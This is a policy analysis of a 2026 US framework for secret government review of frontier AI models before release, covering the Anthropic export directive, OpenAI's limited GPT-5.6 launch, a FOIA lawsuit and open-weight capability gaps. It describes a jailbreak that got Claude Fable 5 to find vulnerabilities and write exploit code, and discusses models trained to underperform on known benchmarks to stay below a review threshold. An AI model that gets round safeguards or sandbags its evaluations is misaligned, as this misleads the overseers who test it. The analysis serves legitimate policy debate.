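Section 3(c), the clause on compulsory licensing, limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. It also prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government, so if officials mishandled a developer's model, the developer would need to rely on a contract or another law.

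Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The NSA is therefore one of the agencies that want to use these models, and its director also sets the threshold for reviewing them. The NSA's expertise is a good reason to involve it, but it may also have uses for early access other than checking safety.

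### The June directive against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

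Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what prompted the directive. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit.

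This is a fairly strong argument from marginal risk. If a small, older model could do the same work, blocking Fable did little to stop an attacker. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor. Officials may also have worried less about these vulnerabilities than about whether a similar trick would unlock the abilities that made Mythos exceptional. Anthropic considered that unlikely. It had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and it believed the bypass had worked only on requests within that margin.

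Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also interrupted more legitimate coding work. Fable passed blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

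Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from its lawsuit to obtain the review framework, states that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. It adds that officials did not disclose which organisations regained access to Mythos first or how they chose them.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. But an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that a model's future outputs do not exist yet, and that Commerce's export-control bureau has said potential access is not a release. Commerce could in principle have put the model itself on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the bureau had rescinded the Biden-era rule that contained the category for model weights. No court ruled on the question before the government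 lifted the controls.

The directive did not violate section 3(c), since Commerce was relying on a different power, but it made the word "voluntary" less reassuring. Developers had just seen a competitor lose its best product at 90 minutes' notice, so they had good reason to show officials their next models early, whether or not any rule required it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That seems a reasonable description of the pressure on the largest developers, although a real licence would come with published conditions.

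After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers, provide computing power and quickly report serious jailbreaks. The company had already spent about ten weeks working with the government on the approach in the June order. It asked for binding rules that applied equally to all frontier developers, and for a "durable, transparent process".

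Anthropic also started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

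If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was almost ready while Anthropic's models were offline. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of partners. Axios reported the request on 25 June and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Its source said that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was normal for models of that calibre. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

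Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. Axios' source called the partners "government-approved". OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI's wording would be accurate whether or not the government approved the partners, since asking for approval would also involve sharing their names.

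OpenAI had shown officials the model and its release plans beforehand. It agreed to the limited launch but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying that would keep the best tools from users and businesses. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that he hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later. That timing matches the 9 July debut reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

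These reviews took place without the framework the order had called for. Quartz found that each company was improvising its own way of keeping officials informed. Officials saw GPT-5.6 first, then a small group of partners, and then the public, which was already close to the order's sequence. Both companies also told the public roughly what had happened and how long it took, which helped observers.

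Section 2(d) of the order also required a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to patch first. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Protect Democracy complains that the announcement did not identify the participating companies or the terms they had accepted. GOLD EAGLE does not decide when a model may be released, but its participants are kept secret, as they are in the review framework.

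### What is known about the August framework

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the review framework was completed by the deadline and that discussions with industry about next steps were under way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft beforehand. The official said the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than those three.

Staff from several companies went over the document with officials on 4 August. According to Forlini's sources, the companies included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some unnamed smaller ones. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also lists Google. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. However, Meta has released many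 open-weight models, and Nvidia's chief executive is a prominent supporter of them.

Forlini described the text at the meeting as a "current draft" and thought it unclear whether officials had finished it. The White House account may still be accurate, because officials could have completed the document on time and then revised it after hearing from companies. The two descriptions do not establish whether the version companies saw in August is the one now in use.

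The table lists the reported contents and the source of each point. "Briefed" refers to Axios's unnamed sources, who were briefed on the August meetings or familiar with them.

| Subject | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Official: the order |
| Length of government access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Official: the order |
| Covered frontier model | Closed, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Briefed |
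| Meaning of "state-of-the-art" and "national security risks" | No clear definition in the framework | Briefed |
| Open-weight models | Outside the framework, which also disclaims any restriction on them after release | Briefed |
| Storage during review | High-security environments | Briefed |
| Access during review | Detailed logs and limits on access by "employees" | Briefed; whose employees is unknown |
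| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Briefed; the full list is unknown |
| Stage of development | Companies should preferably submit models close to public release | Briefed |
| Choice of trusted partners | Joint choice by developer and government | Official: the order; criteria and names unknown |
| Foreign governments as partners | No answer | Unknown |
| Companies that have agreed to take part, and start date | No answer | Unknown |
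| What happens after a bad test result | No answer | Unknown |

Nearly all the details from people briefed on the framework come from one Axios article, which relied on multiple sources. The exclusion of open-weight models has the best support because Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported it separately for Politico's E&E News in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The other details are plausible and fit the order, but outsiders can't check them against the framework because it is unpublished.

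The reported definition is hard to apply. "State-of-the-art" depends on how a model compares with its rivals, so a model that qualifies in August could stop qualifying by December without becoming any safer. The classified threshold in section 3(a) appears instead to be a fixed level of cyber ability. It is unclear whether the framework covers a model that passes this threshold but is clearly behind the best competitor. The threshold may supply the missing definition, in which case developers would have to get it from the NSA before they could plan. "National security risks" might include biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, which would make the framework broader than the benchmarks it is based on.

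Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, which could refer to the developer's employees or the government's. Limiting the developer's own staff would be a demanding rule, because AI companies use new models for research and programming well before releasing them. It could also reduce the risk from internal use, during which the Hugging Face break-in occurred. Limiting government employees would be an ordinary precaution against leaks. This second reading is plausible because the order's reference to insider risk concerns the conditions on the government's own access, though both limits may apply.

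Testing nearly finished models gives a better idea of what users will get and spares developers from handing over early versions they may abandon. But a serious problem found a few weeks before launch is expensive to fix, and the developer may already have used the model internally for months. The order allows developers to approach the government about any model "under development", so the preference for nearly finished models seems to come from the framework or from the officials who explained it.

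Having several agencies review a model could bring in more expertise but make it difficult to tell who is responsible for the result. After the Anthropic dispute, Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of government to approve GPT-5.6. The framework may have made such approval a standing requirement. It is unclear from the known details whether one agency can end a review over another's objections, or what CAISI does now that the security agencies lead the process.

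### What is classified, withheld and public

Axios reported that the threshold and the benchmarking process are classified. Protect Democracy wants the procedure and terms, and is not asking for the threshold or the benchmarking process.

| Status | What it includes | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | The cyber benchmarking process and the threshold for a covered frontier model | Authorised officials; developers and researchers receive assessments "as appropriate" |
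| Unclassified but withheld | The framework's text, the terms of participation, the participating companies, and the criteria and names for trusted partners | Officials; selected companies have seen the text, but it is unclear how much else they know |
| Public | The executive order, the announcements of CAISI's testing agreements, the official statement that the framework is complete, and what developers choose to reveal about their own reviews | Everyone |

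The status of test results is less clear. The assessment process under section 3(a) is classified, but CAISI can conduct evaluations under its agreements in an unclassified setting. Before the reported pause, CAISI could publish some information about its work. A company may also want to announce a good result, as Anthropic did with CAISI's opinion of its safeguards. If only companies disclose results, the public will hear more about the reviews that went well.

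Parts of the withheld category may not exist in writing. For instance, officials might choose trusted partners case by case, without formal criteria. Publishing the framework would then show that they had a great deal of discretion, which would be useful to know.

### The position on 6 December 2026

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. According to Marcus, the heavily redacted records that Protect Democracy obtained under FOIA added little beyond showing that science adviser Michael Kratsios and US chief technology officer Ethan Klein were part of the discussions. Conner reported on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that basic questions remained open, such as which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing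 models with foreign governments.

The framework was probably still unpublished on 6 December. There is no known release of the text since Conner wrote, and the only known leaks are the descriptions given to reporters in August. There is also no known revision, but this is weak evidence that the text has stayed the same, because officials could amend it and tell only the companies involved.

It is also unclear which models have been reviewed under the framework. The reviews of Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and 3.5 Flash Cyber came before officials finished it, and no one has publicly confirmed that any later model was reviewed under it.

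OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most obvious candidate. It is a closed model that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, so it would seem to meet any reasonable version of the reported definition. OpenAI also released it gradually, starting on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its most powerful cyber capabilities were to be limited to a small group of trusted testers.

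This resembles the sequence in the executive order, but OpenAI had its own reasons to be cautious with such a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, describes internal and external tests for jailbreaks, new monitoring and stronger security, but does not mention a federal review. The company may not have taken part in one, or it may have done so under terms that discourage it from discussing the process. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had said publicly that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

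## The dispute over publishing the review framework

On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the review framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The other signatories included Public Citizen and Free Press on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The groups disagree about how much the government should regulate AI, but all oppose it doing so in secret.

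The groups want the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" published. They accept that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but the White House has withheld the whole text.

### What critics think secrecy costs

Critics make several complaints about the secrecy, some stronger than others. The most general concerns public accountability. In a statement published in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that a rulebook can hold AI companies in check only if outsiders know the rules. He compared AI companies to banks, whose outside auditors need to understand what counts as a violation.

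The comparison is imperfect because banking rules are compulsory, while a developer can ignore the review framework without breaking the law. But secrecy also makes voluntary cooperation hard to judge. If a developer announces that it has "completed federal review", outsiders cannot tell whether several agencies tested the model for 30 days or a few officials watched a demonstration.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, was more concerned about the government's conduct. He accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told the Daily Signal that there is "no good reason to hide how the program works" (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). This distinction between the benchmark and the procedure is probably the most useful one in the debate. The executive order also separates the two, classifying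 the benchmarking process but not the review framework.

Several critics think the government has created a de facto licence to release a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases this argument on the June directive against Anthropic and the limited launch of GPT-5.6, which Sam Altman called "bad news". It also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The think tank concludes that no single step amounts to licensing, but the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it.

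Free-market groups have made much the same criticism as the liberal Center for American Progress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The Cato Institute (2026) argued that putting the testing system in a "black box" conflicts with the rule of law.

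All the evidence for de facto licensing comes from before officials finished the framework. It shows that they can put great pressure on a developer, but not that the framework makes their approval a condition of release. Publishing the framework would help settle this. If the text allows a developer to release its model after 30 days whatever the tests find, the criticism becomes weaker. The Center for American Progress also accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

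A related worry is favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes.

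None of this shows that officials have chosen a trusted partner for political reasons. But outsiders cannot check, so even officials who choose fairly cannot prove it. Publishing the selection criteria would only partly solve this, because officials can apply neutral criteria unfairly. Readers would need to see both the criteria and the partners' names to notice unfair choices.

The complaint about unequal treatment of competitors comes partly from companies that did not take part in the discussions. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source labs fear customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

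Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) includes sworn statements that others gave for its lawsuit. Tom Chavez, who founds and finances AI companies, argued that secrecy favours established firms because startups have no government-relations departments. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems and check their compliance, said that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule only if they can read it.

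Arthur Rothrock's company, Legion LegalTech, builds litigation software on frontier models and lost access to two of them in June without notice. He said about 100 organisations reportedly receive covered models before release. He does not know whether his competitors are among them, and he has no way to apply.

These witnesses all have a commercial interest in disclosure, but Rothrock's complaint is convincing because a few weeks with a better model gives a software company a real advantage. Chavez's is less convincing because a new startup is unlikely to train a state-of-the-art model soon, and Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Bohm's argument is strongest for companies that sell testing services, since they could design their products around the government's requirements.

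Secrecy also makes it harder to write good legislation. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said in his statement that the legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". He was referring to SB 813, the bill on voluntary auditors, which California enacted without its legislators seeing the federal text. Becker also worried that federal officials might claim their framework overrides state law.

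Members of Congress have also asked for information. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (U.S. Senate, 2026). In August, a group of senators gave the administration 30 days to explain its standards for restricting models, and asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate, 2026). That compromise would work for Congress, which can receive secrets in private, so the need to inform Congress is a weaker reason for full publication than it first appears. The need to inform state legislators is a stronger reason, because they do not normally get classified federal briefings.

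The last objection concerns outside evaluators, which test models independently of the government. Protect Democracy's complaint points out that they cannot tell whether the federal review checks for the kind of behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. They may therefore repeat the government's work or miss something they assume officials have covered. One gap became public through a leak, when Axios reported in September that the final text had no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

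Evaluators would probably learn most from the benchmark tasks, which Protect Democracy has not requested. The memorandum cites an essay in favour of public, standardised testing tools by Jake Taylor, whom it describes as CAISI's founding director. Publishing the framework would show evaluators which risks officials consider, but it would not give them those tools.

### The freedom of information lawsuit

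On 7 August, three days after officials showed the framework to companies, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four bodies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. The group asked for the framework's full text, its legal authority, and the names of the companies involved or considered. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold.

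FOIA applies to federal agencies but not to the president's immediate staff, so it may not cover two of the four bodies, which are White House offices. Protect Democracy argues that both are agencies because they have their own statutes and functions. The science office has FOIA regulations, and the cyber director's office proposed some in March 2026. The cyber director's office also accepts requests in practice. In December 2025 it acknowledged one from a conservative group, America First Legal (2026), for records of the Biden administration's policies on misinformation. It refused to expedite the request, and the group sued after hearing nothing more. The government later answered Protect Democracy on behalf of all four bodies, so the two offices' status does not seem to have been the obstacle.

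Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed his own request for the framework. He told the Daily Signal that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records".

#### Why speed mattered

An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a FOIA request, but many take much longer. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, the government's backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

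Protect Democracy therefore asked for expedited processing. A requester that mainly informs the public can get this if there is an urgent need to inform people about something the government is doing. Courts in Washington consider three questions:

- whether the matter is a pressing one for the public now;
- whether delay would harm an important interest;
- whether the request concerns federal activity.

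Judges have ordered faster processing when records would otherwise have come too late for public debates, such as those over warrantless wiretapping in 2006 and the census in 2020. Protect Democracy argued that developers release new models every few weeks, so information about each review soon goes out of date. It also pointed out that the law protecting companies that share cybersecurity information, on which GOLD EAGLE depends, was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it.

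The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. A declaration filed with the lawsuit by Protect Democracy (2026) gives the request's tracking number as 26-F-142. America First Legal's request from the previous December was numbered 26-F-103. If the office numbers its requests in order, it had received only about 40 in eight months. That is a small number, though the office may have very few staff to handle them.

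Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of records by the end of the month. The science office then produced the 132 almost entirely blank pages that Marcus described. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

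#### The government's answer

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of these records despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists each record and the FOIA exemptions the government claims for it.

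| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (secret under another law), 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

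The index in the refusal shows that the framework is only seven pages long, so it probably leaves a lot to officials' discretion. The messages concern trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release, and the last one is dated almost seven weeks after the framework. Officials have therefore probably applied the framework, or something like it, to at least one model since August. The index does not identify the model.

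The government found no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. The only record it identified on the legal authority for both programmes was the draft order, which includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue, may have a fuller legal opinion, or officials may never have written one.

Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information. According to Axios, a White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified but defended the decision not to publish it. The October letter said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the text in the meantime. The rules allow them to do so even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part. Courts tend to defer to the government on such judgements, but a judge might reasonably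 ask why officials came to consider the text so dangerous after showing it to staff from several companies.

**Exemption 3** covers information that another law keeps secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with officials. A description of a review procedure doesn't seem to be either, so the claim looks weak for most of the framework.

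The **Exemption 4** claim is more convincing. The government says the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies gave to the cyber director's office. Companies usually keep such lists private, and their rivals would like to see them. But the government claims this exemption only for the messages about partners, and does not claim that the framework itself contains confidential business information.

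Exemption 5 protects the advice and drafts that officials exchange before they make a decision. That fits the draft order well, but not a framework that the White House described as complete. The exemption is also meant for communications within the government, and officials had shared a draft with companies, which sent back changes. The Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) that the exemption did not cover communications with outside groups pursuing their own interests. The government's claim that the records reveal presidential communications may be stronger. Hammond had said that these agencies have no executive privilege, but agencies can withhold records on this ground.

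Even if some exemptions apply, FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government claims that the 60 pages contain no such part. This is hard to believe for the framework, because the executive order already made some of its basic terms public, including the 30-day limit and the joint choice of partners.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. At least one conservative network has objected to secrecy under both presidents. The AFP Foundation sued in 2024 for records about the legal basis of Biden's AI order, and its sister organisation, Americans for Prosperity, signed the September letter.

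### The reasons for secrecy

Officials gave the public very little explanation in August. The official who spoke to Axios defended secrecy as permitted but did not explain why it was desirable. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about the decision not to publish. Mitchell reported that national security and the evolving nature of the document "have been given as defenses", without saying who gave them. Officials gave detailed reasons only in the October letter, when FOIA required them to.

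The national security argument is serious for some of the information. If attackers learned which organisations had an unreleased model with exceptional hacking abilities, they would know where to try to steal access to it. They could also work out which companies had not yet been able to repair their systems. These risks are a good reason to keep the partners' names secret for a time, but they do not apply to a description of how a developer asks for a review.

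The framework is also likely to change. Some people at the August meeting complained of getting little guidance, while others thought this was natural for a procedure that would develop with the technology. Officials might worry that critics would attack every revision, and that officials would then be reluctant to fix mistakes. But developers revise their frameworks in public, and the government could do the same by putting a date on each version.

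Two other arguments for withholding the framework seem stronger than some of those officials have used. First, a developer could exploit a test it knows in advance. Second, the framework is voluntary, and people have a weaker claim to read an arrangement between the government and a few willing companies than to read a law they must obey. CAISI's earlier testing agreements also gave the public little information, and they caused much less controversy.

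The argument that the arrangement is voluntary is unconvincing because officials also help decide which customers get a powerful model first, and customers such as Legion never agreed to the arrangement. After the directive against Anthropic, developers also had reason to doubt how freely they could refuse.

Because the framework is secret, even a participating company trying to follow it in good faith could easily get a detail wrong. According to Axios, officials did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the text, so participating companies were relying largely on memory. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

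News reports of the August meeting do not quote any participating developer on whether the framework should be public. Nolan reported that the companies agreed to the proposed arrangement, but their agreement is little evidence of their views on secrecy. Anthropic had asked for a "durable, transparent process" in July, which suggests that it would favour publishing at least the main rules. Companies in the process also have reasons to keep quiet, because they know more about the rules than their competitors do and depend on the goodwill of officials who can delay their products.

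### Which parts could officials publish?

The arguments for and against publishing apply to some parts of the framework much more than others, so it helps to consider who would be harmed by publishing each part and who is harmed by keeping it secret. Some of these parts may be in separate documents, and others may not exist in writing.

| Part | Who publication could harm | Who secrecy harms |
|---|---|---|
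| Benchmark tasks | The government, whose tests would become less reliable; the public, if attackers learned useful techniques | Outside evaluators, who cannot check the tests |
| Threshold | The government, if developers aimed just below it | Developers planning a release |
| Definition of a covered model | Almost nobody, if it omits the exact threshold | Smaller developers and their investors |
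| Timetable | Almost nobody; a developer, if it included the launch date of a particular model | Customers planning which models to use |
| Security terms | Developers, if the details helped someone steal a model | Developers deciding whether to take part |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Almost nobody | Organisations that would like to apply |
| Names of trusted partners | The partners, as targets for attack; developers, whose rivals would learn about their customers | Competing businesses, and anyone checking for favouritism |
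| Means of contesting a decision | Almost nobody | Developers and would-be partners that officials turn down |

The benchmark tasks should stay secret. If a developer trained a model on them, even by accident, the model might score well only because it had seen the answers. Because a high score brings a government review, a developer in a hurry could also train its model to fail the known tasks while keeping the same abilities elsewhere. Officials could still publish the kinds of skill they test and how often they replace the tasks, which would let outside experts point out obvious gaps.

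The threshold is a harder case. If a model is covered once it completes 60 of 100 simulated attacks, a developer that knows the number can adjust its model to complete only 58 and avoid review, even though the model is almost as dangerous. A threshold described in words is harder to exploit this way. OpenAI already publishes such descriptions for its cyber tiers, but not the exact scores. The government could do the same and tell a developer its score in confidence.

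That description could also serve as the public definition of a covered model. Developers would then know roughly when to approach the government, and a small company would not need a contact in the White House to find out that the framework does not apply to it.

Officials could publish the general security requirements and withhold the technical details. Developers will want to know whether the government must encrypt their weights, log every use and delete its copies after the review. Nobody outside the review needs to know where the servers are or the names of the staff with access. Publishing the requirements would also give the public some idea of whether the government protects these models as well as their developers do.

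The hardest trade-off is over naming trusted partners. Keeping their names secret before a model's release protects them from attack, but if the names are never published, favouritism is almost impossible to detect. A sensible compromise would be to publish them a few months after general release, when early access no longer makes a partner a special target. Developers might still object to revealing their customers, but officials could make later disclosure a condition of becoming a partner, since early access is valuable and no organisation has to accept it. Until then, officials could publish how many banks, utilities and software companies had received each model.

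Officials have no good security reason to hide the selection criteria or the procedure for contesting a decision. A bank or a rural hospital cannot misuse the knowledge that it qualifies for early access, and developers need to know about an appeal procedure to use it. If officials have not written any criteria or allowed any appeals, FOIA does not let them withhold that fact just because admitting it might be embarrassing.

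## What tests show about open-weight models, 2025 and 2026

The review framework covers only closed models, according to people briefed on it. How much this omission matters depends on what open-weight models can do and how well their safeguards last once the weights are public. Researchers have tested both fairly thoroughly, but they know much less about how often attackers use these models or how much harm results.

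### How far behind are they?

Researchers usually measure how many months open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's test score. Lee and Barry (2026) did this for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The strongest open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

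Their scores come from the Cyber ECI, the cybersecurity version of a general index of AI capabilities. Models have often taken different tests, so averaging their results would be misleading. Epoch AI instead estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, by fitting a curve to all the results. In simplified form, if C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty:

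expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If *a* were 0.2, a model 10 points stronger should score 88 percent and one 10 points weaker 12 percent. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

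GLM-5.3 scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Counting back from October to those releases gives the six to seven months. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The index also covers less than its name suggests. Finding unknown software flaws is a separate skill from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that most of the index's roughly fifteen benchmarks measured exploit building when Epoch introduced it.

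*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a smaller gap in December. It used the Progress Index, a measure of general ability that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, calculates with a similar statistical method. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

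The two estimates differ partly because they cover different abilities and different models. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, after Lee and Barry had made their comparison. Both estimates also depend on the date of measurement, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On the day Moonshot released Kimi's weights, the gap was 64 days rather than 93. If Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, as it had planned, the model was only about four to six months behind in hacking when people could first download it.

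Converting points into days exaggerates some differences too. Closed models improve in jumps, so two open-weight models with similar scores can have gaps that differ by months if one narrowly misses a closed model's score and the other narrowly beats it. Kimi scored 14 points more than Ergo, but its gap was about half as long. Raschka also counts only publicly available closed models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

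The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, measured by release date. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

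AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. AISI estimated that one attack, which had 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a well-defended network would be harder to break into.

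CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is consistent with AISI's shorter estimate. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall, so hacking is not always the area where open-weight models trail most.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
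| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

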